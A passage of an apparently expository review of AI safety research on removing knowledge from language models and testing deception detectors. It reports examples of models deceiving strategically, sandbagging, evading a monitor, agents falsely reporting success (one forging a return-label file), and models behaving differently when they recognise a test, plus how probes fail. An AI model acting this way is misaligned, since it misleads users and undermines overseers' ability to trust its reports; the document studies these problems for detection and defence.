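Even without retraining, a model may need a part for the tested prompts but still have other ways to reach the same knowledge. Suppose one part of a model looks up an athlete's sport, a second uses the result to complete sentences, and a third uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. Ablating the second part stops the model from completing "LeBron James plays the sport of", so that part passes a necessity test, but the model can still pick basketball from a list. Ablating the lookup stops both, if the model has no other copy of the lookup.

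Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this idea on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. As in the account of recall behind ROME, MLPs look up the athlete's sport and later components extract it to produce the answer. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing what to change:

- Effect on output: use causal tracing, or a faster approximation of patching, to find the components that most affect the final answer. They expected this to favor the extraction stage.
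- Fact lookup: train probes to read the sport at each layer, and choose the MLPs in the layers where their accuracy rises fastest.

Probes like these don't work for facts with thousands of possible answers. For those facts, the team first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then looked for the MLPs that influence the answer through those components.

They fine-tuned only the chosen components, keeping the number of trainable weights the same for both approaches. In the main sports experiment, they trained each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes and the right one for everyone else. This training edited knowledge rather than removing it, but the tests also measured how much of the original knowledge survived.

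When the question changed to multiple choice, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new sport more often than any others, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited by effect on output regained as much as 63% of the original knowledge, against about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage. Probes could also still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers after edits chosen by effect on output.

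The multiple-choice result has the broadest support because lookup edits also did best on CounterFact. The retraining result comes from a single task. In another, the edits changed the sport of, for example, every basketball player, so retraining on half of them also taught the model about the rest. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing regardless of which components were edited. The probe result partly follows from where the edits were made, because an edit confined to later layers can't change the activations before them.

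These experiments are consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to intervene, but they suggest that a different kind of localization can help. An explanation of what each stage does predicted which edits would still work when the question changed. Removal was incomplete, however, because some of the knowledge came back.

Some facts may also be harder to remove than others because of how the model recalls them. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's circuits to compute a score that predicts this difficulty before unlearning begins. Easy examples depended on shorter, shallower pathways in the early and middle parts of the model, while hard ones depended on longer pathways nearer the output. A developer could use the score to decide which facts to test most thoroughly after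 unlearning.

### Removing knowledge from a known location

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the model stored the facts. When removal fails in such an experiment, the researchers may have picked the wrong location, or the location may not matter for removal. Two teams tried to separate these possibilities by planting knowledge in weights they had chosen, and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

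Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, worked with the value vectors of a model's MLPs. Each neuron in an MLP has one such vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on 90% of the TOFU questions, updating all its weights.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random, and train only those on the remaining questions.
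3. Try to unlearn these remaining questions by changing only the value vectors that learned them.
4. Starting again from the model in step 2, try to unlearn the same questions by changing an equally large random set of other value vectors.

They repeated this with four unlearning methods in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One score combined forgetting and retention over the whole unlearning process, and another measured forgetting at the point where the model had kept 95% of its general usefulness. Knowing the right location made no detectable difference to either score. With one method in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the combined score was 0.619 with the right location and 0.625 with the wrong one. All 16 comparisons had p-values above 0.3, so the differences could easily be chance.

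With only five random seeds per comparison, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a follow-up supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues trained the value vectors to make every MLP's output match that of the model from step 1, which had never been trained on the planted answers. Changing the wrong vectors matched those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the individual weights in most of the model. Text about a group could update only that group's weights. The aim was then to make the models forget the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

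To measure whether an unlearning method changed the right weights, they scored each weight by how much, or in what direction, the method had changed it, then calculated the AUROC for distinguishing planted weights from the rest. The best existing method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, and two others, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, were at chance (0.500). As expected, a simple method given the planted weights' location did much better, reaching 0.915.

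The low scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem. The planted weights are scattered at random, so every attention head and MLP contains about the same share of them. A method that selects whole components therefore can't beat chance, whichever ones it selects, and real knowledge may not be scattered this way.

The results after further training are more informative. Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models on the details of other invented people, then prompted them repeatedly to see how many of the 100 supposedly forgotten people's details leaked. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with the method given the location leaked the fewest.

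Numeric fields were exceptions. SimNPO matched the informed method's resistance for phone numbers and driver's licenses, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. Resistance therefore doesn't always require changing the right weights. The test may also have been too easy in these cases. Boglioni and colleagues say they can't tell whether the larger model's generally lower leakage is real or reflects a weak test.

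The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 10% of MLP value vectors | 15% of individual weights, scattered through most of the model |
| Planting | Fine-tuning on the planted facts alone, with all other weights frozen | Continued pretraining, mixed with general text that updated every weight |
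| Comparison | The same unlearning method in the right place and a wrong place | A method told the location, against different methods that were not |
| Outcome | Balance between forgetting and retention | The same kind of balance, plus leaks after further training |
| Benefit of the right location | None detected | Usually fewer leaks |

The findings can plausibly be reconciled if location matters little for suppressing an answer but more for keeping it suppressed, though neither team has tested this. Changing the wrong value vectors can cancel what the right ones add to the residual stream. The output then looks the same as after real removal, but the answer is still stored and retraining can recover it, as in the toy model where only *g* was 0. Deeb and Roger's experiment fits this account, since they hid the birthdays in one half of a model and recovered them from the other.

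The comparison in *LACUNA* can't establish this by itself, because the informed method also used a different training objective from its rivals. It lacks a control that applies the same objective to an equally large set of wrong weights. SimNPO also lowered the larger model's score on a general knowledge test by 25 to 31 percentage points, so that model's resistance may come partly from its being weaker overall. The simplest test would be to retrain Lee and colleagues' models after unlearning in the right and wrong places. Because they used TOFU, that experiment would also need a model that had never seen the planted facts.

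Both teams planted knowledge late in pretraining or after it, and restricted where in the model it could be stored. Lee and colleagues say it's unclear whether their findings apply to ordinarily trained models. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store a memory in any one place.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

A developer who can't control where a model stores knowledge can try to find the directions that represent it. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called PISCES. It works on the same value vectors that Lee and colleagues studied:

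1. Use a sparse autoencoder to find features that promote words connected with a concept, such as Harry Potter, and have a person check them.
2. Rewrite each value vector as a sum of features, and pick out the vectors in which the concept's features are strong.
3. Set those features to a negative value, rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

PISCES edits the weights permanently, whereas steering with the same features would leave them unchanged. *CRISP* (2025) also makes a lasting change, but by training the model to keep certain features' activations low on text about the target. It picks features that are more active on that text than on other text.

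Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts. They asked each model open questions about the concept, about similar topics and about general knowledge. Then they retrained it on text about the concept, leaving out any text that contained the answers, and asked about the concept again. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of the original model's accuracy:

| Method | Concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Concept after retraining |
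|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 102.3% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

Before retraining, RMU and PISCES are almost indistinguishable. Retraining brings back nearly everything that RMU removed, but only about two thirds of the model's original accuracy after PISCES. This is good evidence that PISCES's feature-based edit reached more of the stored knowledge than RMU did, but not all of it.

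When Gemma 2 2B was retrained after PISCES, its accuracy returned to 51.5% of the original. MEMIT did almost as well, at 52.1%, but it had also reduced accuracy on similar topics to 38% and on general knowledge to 57%. A badly damaged model can be slow to relearn anything, so resistance to retraining counts in a method's favor only if the rest of the model still works.

PISCES misses anything stored outside the MLPs or not captured as a feature by the sparse autoencoder. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads store knowledge too. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, erasure worked better when more of the selected features matched the concept closely. It worked well on golf and baseball but worse on uranium, which is closer to the topics that matter for safety. The negative values may also make the edited vectors suppress the concept as well as deleting it. Further training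 could undo that suppression without teaching the model anything new.

#### Looking for traces

The toy model's two versions produced the same activations, but the weights of one still visibly contained a 5 and a 3. Researchers can try a similar check in a language model by testing whether unlearning changed the value vectors that seem to hold a concept. According to Lee and colleagues, Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that existing methods mostly changed how a model retrieves knowledge and left the value vectors unchanged. Guo and colleagues report that the same team also tried unlearning directly in the MLPs that held these traces of knowledge, but no method succeeded unless it was given the traces' locations.

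An intact trace is a useful warning because it can expose knowledge that the model no longer uses. It is weaker evidence than recovering the knowledge, since a vector can look relevant without being enough to restore a particular fact. A missing trace is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, just as a low probe score doesn't prove that information is absent. Training models to pass the trace test might change only the vectors that the test examines.

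Inspecting weights and retraining complement each other, because inspection can find knowledge that one round of retraining failed to bring back, while retraining can recover knowledge that nobody knew how to read from the weights. Neither method can cover every copy of the knowledge or every possible training run.

### Models that never learned it

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) for the finding that filtering data before pretraining holds up better under later fine-tuning than unlearning does. If the model never had a chance to learn the hazardous knowledge, developers can argue from its training history that the knowledge is absent, without having to find a component that holds it.

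That argument depends on the filter's accuracy. Shilov and colleagues report that the hazardous-biology classifier in that work caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless, and still let through 2% of the hazardous material. A model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from related subjects.

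Shilov and colleagues' own method, which confines biology to removable weights, is called SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking). It treats the training data in three ways:

| Training text | What happens |
|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | It updates only the reserved weights |
| Some of the text labeled as other subjects | The model runs with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest learns to work without them |
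| Everything else, including any mislabeled biology | It can update all the weights |

Most of what a model learns from mislabeled biology text still ends up in the reserved weights. Once these weights have begun to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject produces larger updates in them than other text does. Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the remaining weights, using a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The training data included 144 million tokens of mislabeled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the mislabeled amount. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

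In the Wikipedia experiment, they retrained several models on a mixture of biology and other text. They measured how long each took to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 350 | 92 million |
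| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning took seven times as many steps after SGTM as after RMU. The comparison with filtering is more important, because most unlearning studies lack this control. Even a model that never saw the biology articles eventually learns biology when retrained, so no removal method can guarantee that retraining will fail. At most, we can reasonably expect retraining to take about as many steps as teaching a model that never had the knowledge. SGTM roughly meets this standard, and RMU falls far short of it.

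Part of SGTM's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they stopped early to match that performance, and the difference in resistance disappeared in the later stages of retraining. SGTM still resists retraining about as well as filtering out biology does. The experiments used a very small model and measured only how well it predicts text, so they don't show whether a larger model could carry out a dangerous task. SGTM also needs about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Like data filtering, it probably can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

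#### Is mechanistic evidence needed?

Filtering training data needs no mechanistic evidence in principle. The developer has to show that the filter caught nearly all the relevant text, that the model performs badly on tests of the capability, and that it relearns the capability no faster than expected, none of which requires identifying a component of the model.

SGTM makes a claim about components, but its developers assign biology knowledge to reserved weights instead of discovering where the model stores it. Biology performance falls when those weights are deleted, which shows that they were necessary. To test whether the rest of the model could still supply biology knowledge, a problem called leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained comparison models with known amounts of the target text. They also examined which weights each kind of text updates. This helped explain why the method tolerates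 labeling errors, but their main evidence of removal doesn't depend on it.

Both approaches have to begin before the model learns the capability, so they can't help someone who already has a finished model or a developer who discovers a dangerous capability only after pretraining. Those people have to find the knowledge in the model first, and the experiments on lookup MLPs and concept features suggest that understanding the mechanism can help remove it more effectively. To check the result, they would ideally retrain the edited model alongside a matching model that never had the knowledge. For a large model, training that second model could cost as much as the original pretraining.

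## Evidence for deception detection

Researchers have little to test a deception detector on, because they can't point to a current model that is certainly scheming against its developers, or to one that certainly isn't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this shortage of trustworthy examples is the main obstacle to progress. By contrast, after removing a capability, a developer can in principle compare the model with one that never had it. Deception detectors are hard to test partly because "deception" covers several different things.

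### Lying, role-play and strategic deception

A model lies when it states something it believes is false. It deceives strategically when it tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. In role-play, it may say false things as a character without trying to fool the person who asked for the story. In the invented cases below, a user asks an AI agent to back up some files and the backup fails.

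| What the agent does | Says something it believes is false | Tries to mislead the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success because the backup software wrongly reported success | No | No |
| Reports success while playing a character in the user's story | Arguably | No |
| Reports success because training taught it to do so for anyone named Alice | Unclear | No |
| Reports success, knowing better, so that the user won't replace it | Yes | Yes |
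| Lists the steps that worked and omits the failure, for the same reason | No | Yes |

A perfect detector of false statements would miss the last case, and might raise an alarm over the story.

Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception because developers can handle most other kinds by ordinary means. If a chatbot flatters its users, developers can measure the flattery and train the model to stop. But a model that deceives strategically might recognize the test and behave well until it is over.

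They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but it does so by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through it. Only the poker player deceives strategically. The model that misleads anyone named Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

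### An alarm and a clearance

A detector could support two very different claims, an alarm ("this answer is deceptive") or a clearance ("this model is not deceiving").

A deception alarm needs a signal that tracks deception itself rather than things that often occur with it in the test data, such as an instruction to lie, a fictional setting or a false sentence. As with misuse monitoring, the signal doesn't have to cause the behavior. An alarm that is sometimes wrong can still be useful, because someone can check the flagged answer against logs or other evidence.

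A clearance gives investigators no flagged answer to check. It depends on three premises:

1. The signal did not appear on the inputs that the developers tried.
2. Those inputs included some on which the model would deceive, if it were disposed to.
3. The model cannot deceive without producing the signal.

A complete account of the model's computation could replace the third premise, but nobody has one for a large model.

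If a detector might not work on strategic deception, its failure to flag a model is much weaker evidence of honesty than its measured error rate suggests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a strategic deceiver, and uses a detector that catches 95% of deceivers and never flags an honest model. If the detector does not flag the model, the probability of deception falls to about 0.6%. But if there is an even chance that the 95% applies only to instructed lies and that the detector misses all strategic ones, the probability falls only to about 5.5%. Raising the detection rate on instructed lies from 95% to 100% would hardly change this, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether those lies were the right thing to test.

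### Why trustworthy labels are scarce

To settle that doubt, researchers would need examples they could confidently label as strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think such labels are hard to get because they require claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

A model's misleading behavior may be a plan or just a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, but telling the two apart takes a separate investigation. The same question applies to the backdoored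 models from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiment, so the probes' near-perfect record on them may be weak evidence that the probes can detect strategic deception.

Role-play makes the labels even less clear. Assistants are usually honest, so researchers often put them in fictional situations to get them to lie. In one example from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent whose president asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that they were, but it surrounded the answer with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, so it seemed to be writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made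 Gemini suspicious, so its answers don't establish what it assumed while playing the agent.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. A researcher might label these answers as lies because Gemini normally identifies itself as Gemini, but they could equally be honest answers from a model with a false belief. By contrast, after a MASK prompt, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini again.

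A model sometimes gives a wrong answer as a clumsy way of following instructions, rather than to deceive the user. In an early version of one dataset in the Liars' Bench benchmark (Kretschmar et al., 2025), each prompt contained a biology question, a statement that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. A wrong letter from a model that knew the answer looked like a lie meant to sabotage the user. But when Gemma 3 27B chose a wrong letter, as it often did, it then explained that it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to trick the user would be unlikely to do.

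Observers can often infer what a person or animal believes from what it does and what it wants. A hungry dog that walks to the kitchen presumably believes there is food there. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and in a plain conversation its only actions are statements. If it contradicts itself across contexts, it may take no other action that shows which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict its behavior, but even by this modest standard there is often too little evidence to tell what a model believes.

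A detector trained on instructed lies may still detect strategic ones, since the two may share a mechanism. But a good score on instructed lies doesn't show that they do, and a detector that scores badly on them could still be useful, because it might respond only to strategic lies.

### What would have to be true inside the model

Even if the labels were reliable, a detector would generalize to new cases only if deception involved something consistent inside the model. Smith and colleagues discuss several possibilities.

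Deception would be easiest to detect if some feature were always active when the model deceives. The feature could cause the deception or be a by-product of it, just as stress can give away a human liar without being part of the lie. The opposite extreme is a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies might look like strategic lies, but nothing about how the table stores them would distinguish them from the rest. No real model could be such a table, because it would have to be impossibly large.

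A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may contain no representation of them, because it finds each one through a fresh search of possible moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior whose instances share no internal cause.

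A deception detector would be useful as an alarm if most deception passed through a common mechanism, but clearing a model as non-deceptive requires that all deception pass through it. In late 2025, written reasoning came closest to being such a mechanism, because models struggled to carry out complicated plans without first writing them down. A monitor could therefore look for deceptive plans in the text without reading activations. Smith and colleagues expected this reliance on written reasoning to weaken as models became able to do more reasoning internally.

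### Workarounds and objections

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labeling problem. They think most of them are useful and none is enough by itself.

| Workaround | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Detect any statement that the model believes is false, whatever its purpose | Role-play, trained habits and shifting beliefs make these labels uncertain too |
| Use the model's written reasoning to decide which answers are deceptive | It labels all unwritten deception as honest |
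| Train a known belief into the model, then have it lie about that belief | Researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief |
| Study deception that arises in realistic tasks | Such behavior has many other possible explanations |
| Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalizes | Without examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether it does |

A good argument for targeting falsehood is that a model that deceives needs to be able to say things it knows are false. But a falsehood detector would miss the backup agent that omits the failure, because that agent says nothing false. Smith and colleagues suggest that an overseer could ask follow-up questions and apply the detector to the replies, which would force the agent to confess, evade or lie.

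A model's written reasoning currently provides the clearest labels for deception, because few people would dispute the label when a model writes that it intends to mislead its overseer. But every positive example labeled this way contains words about deceiving, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting those words. Such a probe would miss deception that the model doesn't write about, which a detector of internal signals is supposed to catch.

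Once a model has learned to hide a planted belief, asking it no longer shows whether the planting worked. Researchers can instead use beliefs that affect other behavior, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes the model's advice, but this restricts what they can study. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents also does not implant every belief, and it fails more often with implausible ones.

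Smith and colleagues are most hopeful about realistic tasks, especially for agents that use tools. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which can't happen with a purely conversational model because it takes no actions.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

In the best-known experiment on deception probes, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a safety organization, trained a probe only on simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes the method. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supply the same true statement in both cases, such as one about the blue whale, so the model never chooses to lie. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the sentence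 turns out to be true.

This simple probe transferred well, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging). It also flagged some completely honest answers, and Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

The insider trading test shows how the labeling problem affects these figures. A model plays a trading bot, receives an illegal tip, and may later deny having used it. Smith and colleagues ask whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a character who deceives. The probe's high score is good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes denials from honest reports in this setting, but we can't determine from this experiment which description is right.

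*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested the method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets from Apollo's study, MASK and Liars' Bench, which covers six kinds of lying scenario. The researchers used Apollo's generic instructions and 23 new pairs of instructions about specific behaviors, including 16 kinds of deception such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for the generic probe and the best specific probe on each dataset.

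| Test | Generic probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liars' Bench, convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721, only slightly above the generic probe. The gap between 0.721 and 0.797 is the paper's main evidence that different kinds of deception need different probes. That gap is probably somewhat too large, because choosing the best of many probes after seeing the results favors probes that scored well by chance as well as those that are a good match. Tests on synthetic data suggest that developers who know in advance which kind of deception they are looking for can often get some of the benefit of a matched probe.

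Probes trained separately on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the activations for nearly every dataset contained a signal that separated the two classes, but no single signal worked on all of them. This weakens the case for clearing a model of deception because any one probe found none.

The highest score in the table, for the convincing game, also deserves some suspicion. Smith and colleagues modeled their Gemini-as-Qwen experiment closely on that game and concluded that their version had probably changed the model's beliefs. If the original game does the same, the model may believe the statements that are counted as lies.

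The researchers also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar. The researchers conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of the statements. The results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that the probes detect which instruction the model received.

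### When a truth probe reads something else

An instruction to lie and a lie are hard to separate in data where they always occur together. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same problem in a different kind of detector, a probe that reads whether the model represents a statement as true. An overseer could raise an alarm if the probe's reading disagrees with the model's answer.

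In the experiment, the model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Researchers often train truth probes on honest answers because these are easy to label, so suppose they train this probe only on conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

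To see what goes wrong, write +1 for a bit or answer of 1 and −1 for 0. Suppose the activations represent both the true bit and the prescribed answer, and compare two probes:

*probe A = 0.2 × true bit + 0.8 × prescribed answer*

*probe B = 0.8 × true bit + 0.2 × prescribed answer*

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ally | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
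| Rival | +1 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Rival | −1 | +1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Both probes are always correct on allies. Probe B is still accurate on rivals, but probe A is wrong in every case. An overseer who used probe A as a lie detector would miss every lie the model told a rival as prescribed, because the probe's reading would match the model's answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every trial. Truth probes trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore easy to read, though someone who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

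Adding conversations with rivals to the training data rules out probe A, because the true bit and the prescribed answer now differ. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. The experiment therefore shows that the information was there, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

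Testing on additional honest conversations would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different sets of instructions to deceive rivals. For one set, a probe retrained for those instructions and an unchanged probe trained under other instructions were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. But on conversations with rivals, the retrained probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the unchanged probe's was 0.986.

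The prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probes may have read a stored copy of the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this problem with a task where the model had to compare two numbers to work out the bit. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. That delay is evidence against copying. However, none of the models lied reliably in this harder task, so the task did not reproduce the combination of consistent lying and a near-zero probe score.

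In the reward-trained Gemma, pushing the activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Aliasing may explain some other failures of deception detectors, such as the below-chance score of 0.374 on MASK's known facts, but Jayabahu does not claim to have shown this. In a related check, instruction-trained probes could still tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one when the model's reply stated no value and so could not be a lie. So a high score at telling the two instructions apart is not by itself evidence of lie detection.

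The remedy, training on both honest and deceptive cases, raises the labeling problem again because a developer may not have labeled deceptive cases for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

### Agents that misreport their work

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected deceptive reports without telling the models to lie. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and added pressure with, for example, a broken file, a notice from someone in authority or a limit on searches. The benchmark has 477 variants of 257 tasks. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One model told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label.

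A second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. It counted a report as deceptive only if it materially misled the user, so openly admitted failures did not count. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of the nine models tested, with deceptive reports in 24.8% of the runs that received a clear verdict. Claude Opus 5 had none in 472 such runs. If the judge missed nothing, the rule for rare events given earlier puts Claude Opus 5's rate on similar tasks below about 0.6%. This result is useful for ordinary office work, but it doesn't show what the model would do when the stakes were higher.

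These labels avoid much of the doubt about role-play because they depend on whether an agent's statements match its actions, not on its intent. As a result, an agent that reports success out of habit gets the same label as one that wants to hide a failure.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a probe could find the misleading reports. They fed transcripts of Gemini's runs to GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for falsification, meaning explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others.

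| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

A detector with an excellent AUROC missed four fifths of the cases at a strict threshold. The test had only 37 cases, so each one moves the catch rate by almost three percentage points, and the exact figures could easily change in a larger test.

The table reports false alarms per turn but catches per run, so it is hard to judge how many honest runs the probe would flag. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs with 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark. The false alarms probably cluster in fewer runs. If the AUROC compares whole runs, at most about 5% of the other runs can have passed the 2% threshold, because any that passed scored higher than the 16 deceptive runs that fell below it.

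The more basic limitation is that the probe had access only to GLM's activations, not Gemini's. GLM was reading about Gemini's work and had no part in any deception. The experiment is evidence that a reader model's activations can reveal a mismatch between a report and the record, which could support an alarm about the report. It provides no evidence about Gemini's intent. A text classifier trained on the same transcripts and labels would be the natural comparison, since probing a model that only reads the transcripts may add little to what the text already shows.

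The study also provides little evidence about deception by omission. A combined detector for false claims, concealment and evasive wording had only two more positive runs to detect than the falsification probe, and it caught 35.9% of all its positive runs at the 2% threshold.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers also look for deception in models they are about to release, and they report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The most detailed examples here come from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used sparse-autoencoder features, graphs of the influences between features, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

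Some of this work supports alarms. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic identified features for concepts such as deception and cheating on tasks, and used them to flag transcripts during training. This is a sensible way to choose which transcripts people should read. Testing whether the deception feature responds only to acts of deception, or also to stories and discussions about it, requires the same controls as for any other probe.

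The card for the later Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This evidence helps rule out innocent mistakes, but it doesn't show deception, since a model can knowingly break a rule without hiding it or misleading anyone.

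Other findings concern test awareness, which matters for clearance because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can pass every test. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of test awareness and repeated its behavioral audit. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other measures changed little.

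This was an intervention, so it supports a causal claim that the suppressed representations affected some of the behavior under test. Comparing it with suppression of unrelated directions at the same strength would strengthen the claim. Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests. The steering also seems to have reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested more than its unstated awareness, so the true effect could be larger.

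In the audit reported in the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The result is a reason to trust the audit less, but it doesn't show how much less.

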